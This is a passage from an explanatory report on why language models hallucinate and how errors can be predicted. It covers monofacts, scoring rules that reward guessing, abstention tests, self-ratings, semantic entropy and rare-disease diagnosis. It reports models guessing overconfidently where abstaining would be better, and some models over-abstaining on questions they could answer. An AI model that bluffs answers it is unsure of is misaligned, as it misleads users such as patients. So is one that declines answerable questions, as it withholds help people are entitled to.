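Invented scholarly references are harder for the theory to explain. Authors, journals and catalogues all repeat a paper's details, so most references appear more than once. Yet models are known to invent references, and Smith and colleagues found many invented ones in their test of 38 models. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such details less well than a database does.

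They give a simpler example of an unsuitable model, one that predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because its input doesn't include "She". If the sentence starts equally often with "She" and "He", the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

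The theorem also gives no statistical reason for errors when the relevant document is in the model's input. Software could in principle check the answer against the document and discard anything that doesn't match.

### A controlled test of the theory

Nobody can count how often each fact appears in the training text of most current models. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2026) therefore built training sets in which they controlled the counts. A "monofact" is a fact that appears exactly once in the training set.

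They first trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records, each with two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false records stayed below the share of monofacts because miscalibration also rose, which the theorem allows.

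The researchers also fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and again found more hallucination when more biographies appeared only once. They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating a random 5% of the biographies ten times. Doing this at the end of training cut the hallucination rate of one model, T5-Small, by about 40% without reducing its accuracy on direct questions. This is surprising because developers usually remove duplicates from training text.

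The remedy is hard to generalise. In two GPT-2 models, repeating facts at the start reduced hallucination by 8–10%, but repeating them near the end increased it. A model may also mention the repeated facts too often. All four models are old and very small by current standards, and the biographies were artificial. Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

### Guesses that turn out to be discoveries

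A model that only repeated recorded facts would make no false claims about lung disease, but it could never suggest a cause that was not already known. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) argues that discoveries and hallucinations both come from the statements a model produces without having seen them in training.

Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, any unseen statement is almost certainly false, which leaves almost no room for discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't confirm or rule out. If a fraction γ of what a model proposes from this frontier is true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false proposal. That is one discovery per false proposal at γ = 0.5 and one per nine at γ = 0.1.

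To test the idea, the researchers trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to name a material from its chemical elements, desired properties and crystal structure. The training materials came from a 2024 version of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in the 2025 version. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. Both models correctly named more of the new materials as this share rose. The same happened when the models had to find a small change to a DNA sequence that would produce a particular pattern of gene activity.

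As the share of training facts seen only once rose, gpt-oss-20b produced more correct new formulas and more false ones on unseen materials from the same database version as the training data. A developer who removed rare facts to reduce hallucination might therefore also lose some useful guesses. Wrong guesses are easier to tolerate in a laboratory, which can test ten proposals and discard nine, than in medicine, where a patient asking about a diagnosis usually can't test the answers.

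How well the model guessed also depended on the field. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b only on DNA, it did much worse at naming materials, and the share of DNA examples it saw only once made no difference. When they trained it on both DNA and materials, seeing more DNA examples only once generally helped with materials too. The researchers counted a guess as a discovery only if it exactly matched the recorded answer, so they may have missed other valid materials.

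### Scoring that rewards guessing

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain, but the model would then score lower on most benchmarks. An ordinary benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten popular benchmarks, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and its guidelines may still rate "I don't know" below a reasonably helpful answer that contains factual errors.

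Two OpenAI models show how much accuracy can hide. The researchers tested both on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is better by accuracy alone, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models to answer every question, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from abstaining.

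Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p*, the probability of being right, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any chance of being right makes guessing better than abstaining. A model that assigns a 60% probability to a diagnosis should answer when the penalty is 1, because the expected score is 0.2. At a penalty of 3 the expected score is −0.6, so it should abstain.

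With a penalty of 1, the results in the table give o4-mini −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. GPT-5-mini is now well ahead, though both would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

### Telling the model what an error costs

The right penalty for a wrong guess depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but one about the weight limit of a lift could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule as part of the question. They would add these rules to existing benchmarks, because developers give much less attention to separate hallucination tests.

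To see how this would change developers' incentives, they tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The table shows accuracy on SimpleQA when the questions came without any mention of scoring, and the average score per question when they came with a stated penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with a stated penalty | Score with a stated penalty and the check |
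|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when the penalty was stated. A developer competing on accuracy would therefore leave it out. The experiment was meant to compare scoring rules, not the models, which ran at their default settings.

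The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right. The models had been instructed to answer only when they were more than 75% likely to be right, so all four were overconfident.

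Smaller open models follow such instructions even less well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of models with three to eight billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%.

With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious. Abstention was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. Without the line, abstention was much lower, but it still fell by 5.5 points. One version made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining to answer at a low threshold and then answering at a higher one.

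Moon also trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow stated thresholds. At 75%, a threshold it had not seen in training, the model answered only about 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered more than 93%. A developer could instead apply the threshold with separate software that estimates the chance of an error, but Moon found that this can also fail when the software is tuned on one set of questions and used on another.

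Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A patient's mother won't tell a chatbot how many points to deduct for a wrong answer about microlithiasis. Even a model that follows stated penalties perfectly would have to judge how serious an error is when the user doesn't specify a penalty.

### How often current models guess

Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. A right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one and abstaining counts as zero, and the total is scaled to between −100 and 100. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

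When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining from every question. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but gave wrong answers to about half of the questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of only 36% but got the best score, 4.8, because it abstained more often. Larger models tended to be more accurate, but they were not consistently better at abstaining.

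The best model also depended on the field, which the overall ranking does not show. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

Scores have risen sharply since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and gives no answer, or only a partly correct one, to the other 9%. The best model now answers far more questions correctly, but it still gives wrong answers to more than half of the rest.

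Other models guess much less. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. A low rate does not show that a model is useful, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In an earlier ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

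Tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions show that a cautious model can also decline questions it should answer. In *Know2Guess* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of those it was expected to answer. The newer Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the questions where it should have and only 6% of those it was expected to answer, so a model can abstain less where it should answer without guessing much more elsewhere.

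The wording of a question also affects how often models guess. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested open models on concepts that don't exist. The models made up an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but said it existed 16.2% of the time when asked whether it did. Someone who asks a model to explain an unfamiliar term may therefore get a confident, made-up answer from a model that would have said the term doesn't exist if asked directly.

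#### A test in a thinly studied field

Arctic science has relatively few observations, and they are spread unevenly across the region. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) made 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers. Each had one right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". They also made a second version of each question, replacing the right answer with a wrong one so that abstaining was the only correct choice.

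The table shows five of the eight models. The last column gives the approximate share of answers that were right when a right answer was available, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Abstained, right answer available | Abstained, right answer removed | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
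| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average across the eight models. Wilcox and colleagues count an abstention as an error when the right answer is available, but a model that doesn't know the answer should abstain either way. The last column suggests that Astra's caution was useful, because it was right about nine times in ten when it answered. Terra never abstained when a right answer was available, and it was wrong about half the time.

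When no right answer was available, even Astra chose a wrong one about a quarter of the time. A user would not have expected this from its record on the other version. Language models wrote and verified the questions, and no Arctic scientist checked them, so some of the options marked wrong may be right. The test also gave the models an explicit option to abstain, which an ordinary question doesn't.

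## Whether people, the model itself or other software can foresee a wrong answer

A model that guesses does less harm if its likely errors can be predicted. The prediction could come from the user, from the model's own rating of its answer, or from a separate program trained on the model's past results. Each can work quite well on familiar kinds of question, but all three become less dependable in a new domain, where there are few past results to learn from.

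### What people infer from a few answers

Most people judge a model by trying it out. If it answers a college physics question correctly, they may expect it to do school arithmetic correctly too, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these inferences in an online survey, reported in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, and the survey produced 18,972 pairs of estimates.

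For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change what people expected of the other. When expectations did change, they followed a pattern. BERT, an early Google model, learned to predict from the text of two questions whether people would revise their estimate, and did so better than larger and newer models.

People's inferences can be consistent and still mislead them. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that get all arithmetic right. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. A user who tries both models may rightly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do all of mathematics. The user then gives the first model only the 100 arithmetic questions,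 which it gets right, and gives the second all 300, of which it gets 200 right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, the first model scores 100 and the second scores 0, even though the second can answer everything the first can.

The researchers used their survey to estimate which questions people would give to real models. When mistakes mattered little, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose for them, because a short trial had made people overconfident. The participants saw only one answer at a time, from an unnamed model, so the survey doesn't show how well people judge a model they have used regularly for a long time.

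### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

A user can also go by how hard a question looks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve versions of BLOOM. The models had five kinds of task:

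- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling words of three to 20 letters
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another
- answering science questions, from basic to graduate level
- rearranging or reformatting information, such as a patient's list of drugs.

Each task came in 15 wordings. The researchers also surveyed people about how hard the questions were and gave each one a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50.

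The models were less accurate on questions that people considered harder, so people's judgments of difficulty helped to predict errors. But even the easiest questions were almost never easy enough for users to count on a right answer. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

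The oldest models often produced text that did not answer the question, so their failures were obvious. Later models gave plausible wrong answers in place of much of this text, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. The models did not consistently avoid hard questions more than easy ones. Later models were less sensitive to wording, but some wordings that helped with hard questions led to more errors on easy ones.

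In a second survey, people judged whether the models' answers were right. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could see were hard. Easy sums and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which both the models and the people checking them made few mistakes. An anagram is easy to check because anyone can compare the letters. Most participants were not experts, so a specialist might catch more errors in their own field.

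These results are out of date. None of the 32 models used outside tools or the long reasoning that is standard today. Some newer models also decline to answer far more often, as GPT-5-mini did on short factual questions.

More recent evidence on human difficulty is mixed. In *The Shared Word* (2026), van Noord and Voors tested people and models on 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to a single word. The answer to one puzzle is *advocaat*, which is a football coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch word for "lawyer". Three people attempted each puzzle. The table shows how often four models solved the puzzles that none, one, two or all three people had solved.

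| Model | No one | One person | Two people | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 6.4% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest reasoning setting | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

Most models did better on puzzles that people found easier. One reason may be that both people and models did better when the answer was a common word. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly three-quarters of the 43 puzzles that no person had solved. A user who didn't give it those puzzles would lose many right answers, and would still get a wrong answer on about one in 20 of the puzzles that everybody found easy.

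Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, found no such relationship when language models graded short answers written by schoolchildren. The study combined 890 results from research on this task and measured how hard each question was to grade by how closely human graders agreed. This difficulty had no observable effect on how well the models did, and some of the questions easiest for people to grade were the hardest for models. There were only ten questions, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

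Hardy suggests that children's spelling may be part of the trouble. A teacher can easily read a word that a child has spelled by ear, but a model receives an unusual string of tokens. How hard people find a question is probably a good guide to whether a model will get it wrong only when both find it hard for the same reason, and in a new domain a user has little way of knowing whether they do.

### Asking the model to rate its own answer

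If people can't tell which answers are wrong, the model's own rating of its answers might help identify them. Researchers usually judge such ratings by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the same measure as the AUC that Zech and colleagues used for X-rays. Here it is the chance that a right answer has a higher rating than a wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a model gives three right answers ratings of 9, 8 and 6 out of 10, and two wrong answers ratings of 8 and 5. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher rating in four pairs, the lower rating in one, and the same rating in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. A model that rated every answer 9 would have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

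AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. If a model gave every right answer a confidence of 99% and every wrong one 98%, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, even though its confidence in the wrong answers would be far too high. Anyone who wants to act on a stated probability also needs the model to be well calibrated.

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, science and understanding other people. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. It also rated six other things, including its ability to do the task, the effort required and how pleasant the task was. The researchers treat these ratings as signals that may help predict errors, not as evidence that a model can observe itself.

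Confidence was rarely the best predictor of wrong answers. Ratings of effort and ability usually did better, and a high effort rating meant an error was more likely. Replacing confidence with the best rating for each model raised the AUROC by an average of 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the type of model and task difficulty. Confidence was almost always too high, while effort gave less optimistic estimates. Ratings of pleasantness and similar qualities added almost nothing.

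These gains are harder to obtain in a new domain. The best rating varied across domains without a clear pattern, and the researchers could identify it only because they knew which answers were right. Averaging all seven ratings gave worse predictions than confidence alone. A program that learned to combine them did better, but it also needed answers that someone had already marked.

Errors were easier to predict on questions that called for recalling a fact than on those that required several steps of reasoning, and easier on questions with an objective answer than on matters of judgment. Effort was usually the best predictor of errors on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were more often best on recall. A difficult diagnosis combines recall with reasoning and judgment, so errors in it may be among the harder ones to predict.

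An accurate rating helps only if the model abstains when the rating is low. The researchers gave several models hard questions under six conditions, which differed in whether the model could abstain and what it had to assess first. The table shows what share of the answers they gave were right, for five of the models under three of the conditions.

| Model | Had to answer | Could abstain | Could abstain, after assessing effort, ability and confidence |
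|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 53.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 32.2% | 41.5% |
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 53.2% |

The assessment helped DeepSeek and Claude most, though more than half of Claude's remaining answers were wrong. Gemini hardly improved. Its ratings helped predict which questions it would get wrong, but it answered those questions anyway. In such a case, separate software that reads the rating and decides whether to withhold the answer might work better than leaving the decision to the model.

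#### Ratings before the answer

*RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models could predict how good their answers would be before writing them. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded each answer as "great", "ok" or "bad", and the researchers checked how often the prediction matched the grade. The questions came from five datasets covering medical diagnosis, factual trivia, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university exams.

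The predictions' accuracy varied widely between datasets. Models trained to reason often did better, while smaller ones were typically no better than random guessing, and sometimes worse. The researchers gave each model a "report card" listing its most common grade on each dataset. This improved the smaller models' predictions by up to 55% on average across the datasets, and extra training on past grades improved them by up to 52%. On the medical questions, the report card greatly improved even the predictions of the large Llama 3.3 70B. Neither method helped much on scientific programming.

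A report card gives only one typical grade per dataset, so it can make predictions more accurate without helping anyone tell good answers from bad ones within that dataset. It also can't be written for a domain in which nobody has graded the model.

### Checking whether repeated answers agree

Another approach measures how much a model's answers vary, rather than relying on what the model says about itself. A model that doesn't know a fact may make up a different answer each time it is asked. Counting different texts would overstate the variation, because "SLC34A2" and "The cause is a mutation in SLC34A2" name the same gene. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore measured variation in meaning.

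The method samples several answers to the same question and uses a language model to group them. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, *p* is the share of answers in each group, and the semantic entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the groups.

Suppose a model answers a question about the gene behind microlithiasis ten times. If all ten answers name the same gene, the entropy is 0. If seven name one gene, two name another and one names a third, it is 0.80. If all ten name different genes, it is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. A high value means the model is probably making something up. A user can calculate the entropy without knowing the right answer, so the method can be applied in a new domain straight away.

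Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. A model that has learned to associate fine spots across both lungs with tuberculosis may diagnose tuberculosis in all ten answers about a patient with microlithiasis. The entropy is then 0, as it would be if the diagnosis were right. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and don't claim that it finds consistent ones.

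The value of agreement therefore depends on whether a model's errors mostly repeat or mostly vary. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions in a familiar domain several times. It gets 800 consistently right, and on 80 of the other 200 it gives the same wrong answer every time. When its answers agree, it is right 800 times out of 880, or 91%. In a new domain, it might get only 500 consistently right and repeat a wrong answer on 400. Its agreeing answers would then be right 500 times out of 900, or 56%, though the user would see the same agreement in both domains.

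### Assessors and general scales

An assessor is a separate program that estimates, before a model answers a question, whether the answer will be correct. A hospital could use one to send risky questions to a doctor or a different model. Most assessors learn from the wording of past questions and tend to do poorly when the subject changes, because words that signalled difficulty in one field may not do so in another.

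Several of the researchers who had studied human difficulty tried to describe questions in more general terms. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, built an assessor in four steps:

1. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands. Eleven concern general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person.
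2. GPT-4o read 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and gave each a level from 0 to 5 on every scale. It also estimated how hard the answer would be to guess, which is much easier with four options than with none.
3. Fifteen language models answered all the questions.
4. For each model, a program learned to predict success from the 19 numbers that described a question. The program was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many simple decision trees.

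As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer a question with each step up a scale, from roughly one in 100 at level 3 to one in 10,000 at level 5. The researchers did not test this on a sample of the population, but they did compare the levels GPT-4o gave a sample of questions with those that five of the researchers had agreed on. Agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

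A question about the gene behind microlithiasis would probably score high on scientific knowledge and unusualness but low on reasoning. The unusualness scale is meant to estimate how likely a question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. GPT-4o has to rate this from the question alone.

#### Ability profiles

The same scales can describe a model. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues plotted the model's success rate against the level of the questions, leaving out any question with a higher level on another scale, and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, so a model with an ability of 4 can still fail questions at or below level 4.

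A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, need only levels 2 and 1, and the model got 90.5% right. Questions in the hard part of OlymMATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems, need levels of around 4 or 5, and it got 13.3% right. Someone who knew only that both benchmarks test mathematical reasoning would not have expected such a difference.

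The scales also showed that many benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but its questions differ mainly in how much searching through the given information they require. A hospital that took a high score as evidence of skill in calculation could misjudge how well the model would handle a harder formula in a shorter note.

#### How well the forecasts carry over

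Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two others that worked directly from the text of the question. One used a standard method of turning words into numbers, and the other was a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with extra training for the purpose. The table gives the average AUROC across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. To test the assessors on new tasks, the researchers left whole tasks out of the training data.

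| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 18 scales and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Words turned into numbers | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The general scales were no better than the fine-tuned model at ranking questions from familiar tasks, but their performance dropped less on new tasks. When the researchers left out whole benchmarks, their assessor's AUROC fell to 0.75, and those of the other two fell much further. A forecast based only on a model's average score has an AUROC of 0.5, because it is the same for every question.

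The assessor was also well calibrated. The average gap between its forecasts and the actual success rate was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.75, a hospital that wanted to stop 80% of the 300 wrong answers would also have to send about 320 of the 700 right ones to a doctor. With an AUROC of 0.84, it would send about 200. In both cases, 60 wrong answers would still get through.

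The forecasts carried over least well for reasoning models, which now lead the field. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that moving to new benchmarks lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They suggest this is because the 20 benchmarks don't cover every combination of demands and contain too few questions hard enough for the best models to get wrong. More varied and harder questions might therefore improve the forecasts, but the researchers haven't yet shown this.

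Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for a general audience, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will perform on unfamiliar tasks. In the 2025 version of the paper, the AUROC for these two models is 0.88 and 0.87 respectively on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. If the 88% comes from these figures, it is an AUROC for familiar tasks, not an accuracy for unfamiliar ones.

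All the questions had a clear right answer that a program could check, and the researchers left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones. The results are therefore little evidence about conversations in which a patient describes symptoms over several messages.

### Item response models

Exam designers have long had their own way of predicting who will answer what. In item response theory, each person has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, it is

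chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ is the same S-shaped function that Smith and colleagues used for scholarly references. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

Researchers normally estimate a question's difficulty from the results of those who have already answered it, so the method can't be applied directly to a new question. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, estimated difficulty from the question's text instead. They also described each model by several abilities rather than one, so that a model could be strong on one kind of question and weak on another. They trained their program on one collection of questions, such as mathematics problems or facts from Wikipedia, and tested it on new questions from that collection and on ten other collections.

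Their results separate two kinds of forecast: ranking different models on the same question, which helps a buyer choose between them, and ranking different questions for the same model, which helps a user decide when to trust it. Within a collection, the program did well at both. In other collections, it could rank models to some extent, depending on how similar the collections were, but its AUROC for ranking questions was much closer to 0.5, the level of chance.

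Even these results are better than typical, because Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile. For ranking questions, about nine models in ten had an AUROC at or below the published figure.

The study did not test the general-scales assessor, which had the advantage of training on dozens of tasks at once. The study's results are closer to those of the assessors that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, which also relied on the text of the questions and did badly on new benchmarks. Together, the two studies suggest that an assessor needs both general descriptions of difficulty and training on many domains. Shang and colleagues advise against replacing tests on representative questions with such forecasts.

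### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers instead of a single one. It guarantees, rather than just estimates, how often the list will contain the right answer, a rate called the coverage.

Suppose a clinic uses a model that gives a probability to every possible diagnosis, and wants 90% coverage. It takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed, and notes the probability the model gave to each patient's correct diagnosis. It sorts these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as its threshold. If the threshold is 4%, the clinic's list for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 4%.

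The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient with the other 99 by the probability that the model gave to each patient's correct diagnosis, highest first. If the new patient does not differ systematically from the others, they are equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. They therefore have a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the correct diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces longer lists, which may be too long to be useful.

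The condition that nothing sets the new patient apart is called exchangeability, and it requires every possible order of the 100 patients to be equally likely. This holds if all of them are drawn at random from the same population, but not if the first 99 came from a city hospital and the new one comes from a rural clinic with different diseases, or if the developer has updated the model in the meantime. The guarantee then no longer applies, and no one can tell this from the list alone.

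Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose 50 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have notes in Amharic, which the model can't read properly. The lists could miss the correct diagnosis for all 50 of these patients and contain it for 900 of the other 950 (94.7%). The clinic would still have the 90% coverage it was promised, because the lists would be right for 900 of its 1,000 patients.

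The clinic can protect the minority by setting a separate threshold from past patients in that group, but it needs enough of them. With *n* past patients ranked from the highest number to the lowest, the threshold for 90% coverage is the number in place 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. For nine patients, that is the ninth place, which holds the lowest number. For eight, it is also the ninth place, which doesn't exist, so the clinic would have to list every possible diagnosis to guarantee that coverage.

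Setting a separate threshold for each disease has the same limitation. A hospital with only two or three confirmed cases of microlithiasis would have to put the disease on every patient's list to guarantee 90% coverage for it.

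## Medical evidence: rare diseases and under-represented patients

Rare diseases are the clearest measured case of sparse data, because doctors can confirm each diagnosis and databases record roughly how many people have each disease. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, compared COPD with relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage, such as in the ears, nose and airways. They took 28 published Chinese cases of each disease and reworded them to sound more like patients. Four Chinese models first received only the patient's history and ranked three likely diagnoses. They then received the examination and test results and gave a final diagnosis.

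| Model | COPD, first guess | COPD, final | Rare disease, first guess | Rare disease, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 36% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 89% | 93% | 11% | 25% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 89% | 82% | 7% | 29% |

DeepSeek and Kimi had identical scores on COPD at both stages, but their final scores on the rare disease were 46 percentage points apart. A hospital that tested them only on COPD would have had no reason to prefer either. Leftdoctor GPT, the only one of the four built for healthcare, had the lowest first-guess score on the rare disease.

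Relapsing polychondritis is not only the rarer of the two diseases but also affects several organs, so a model has to combine more varied evidence to recognise it. The researchers found 61 reasoning errors behind the wrong final diagnoses in cases of the rare disease. In 21 of them, a model failed to account for evidence against its answer, such as a negative test. In only nine, a model chose a common disease despite identifying clues to the rare one.

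### Why published accuracy varies so much

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. On average, the first diagnosis on a system's list was right 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 35.1% to 51.6%). Eleven of the 19 results came from systems based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old.

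The average is a poor guide to any particular use, because almost none of the variation between results was due to chance. Systems averaged 52.0% on RareBench, a family of public benchmarks, but 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, a collection of published cases converted into standard symptom terms. Nguyen and colleagues examined whether the share of ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in a million, explained the variation. The table shows how models did without retrieval or extra training.

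| Benchmark | Ultra-rare diseases | Cases per disease | First diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 2.3 | 64.5% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 3.7 | 15–46% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 1.0 | 16–20% |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 7–8 | 15–24% |

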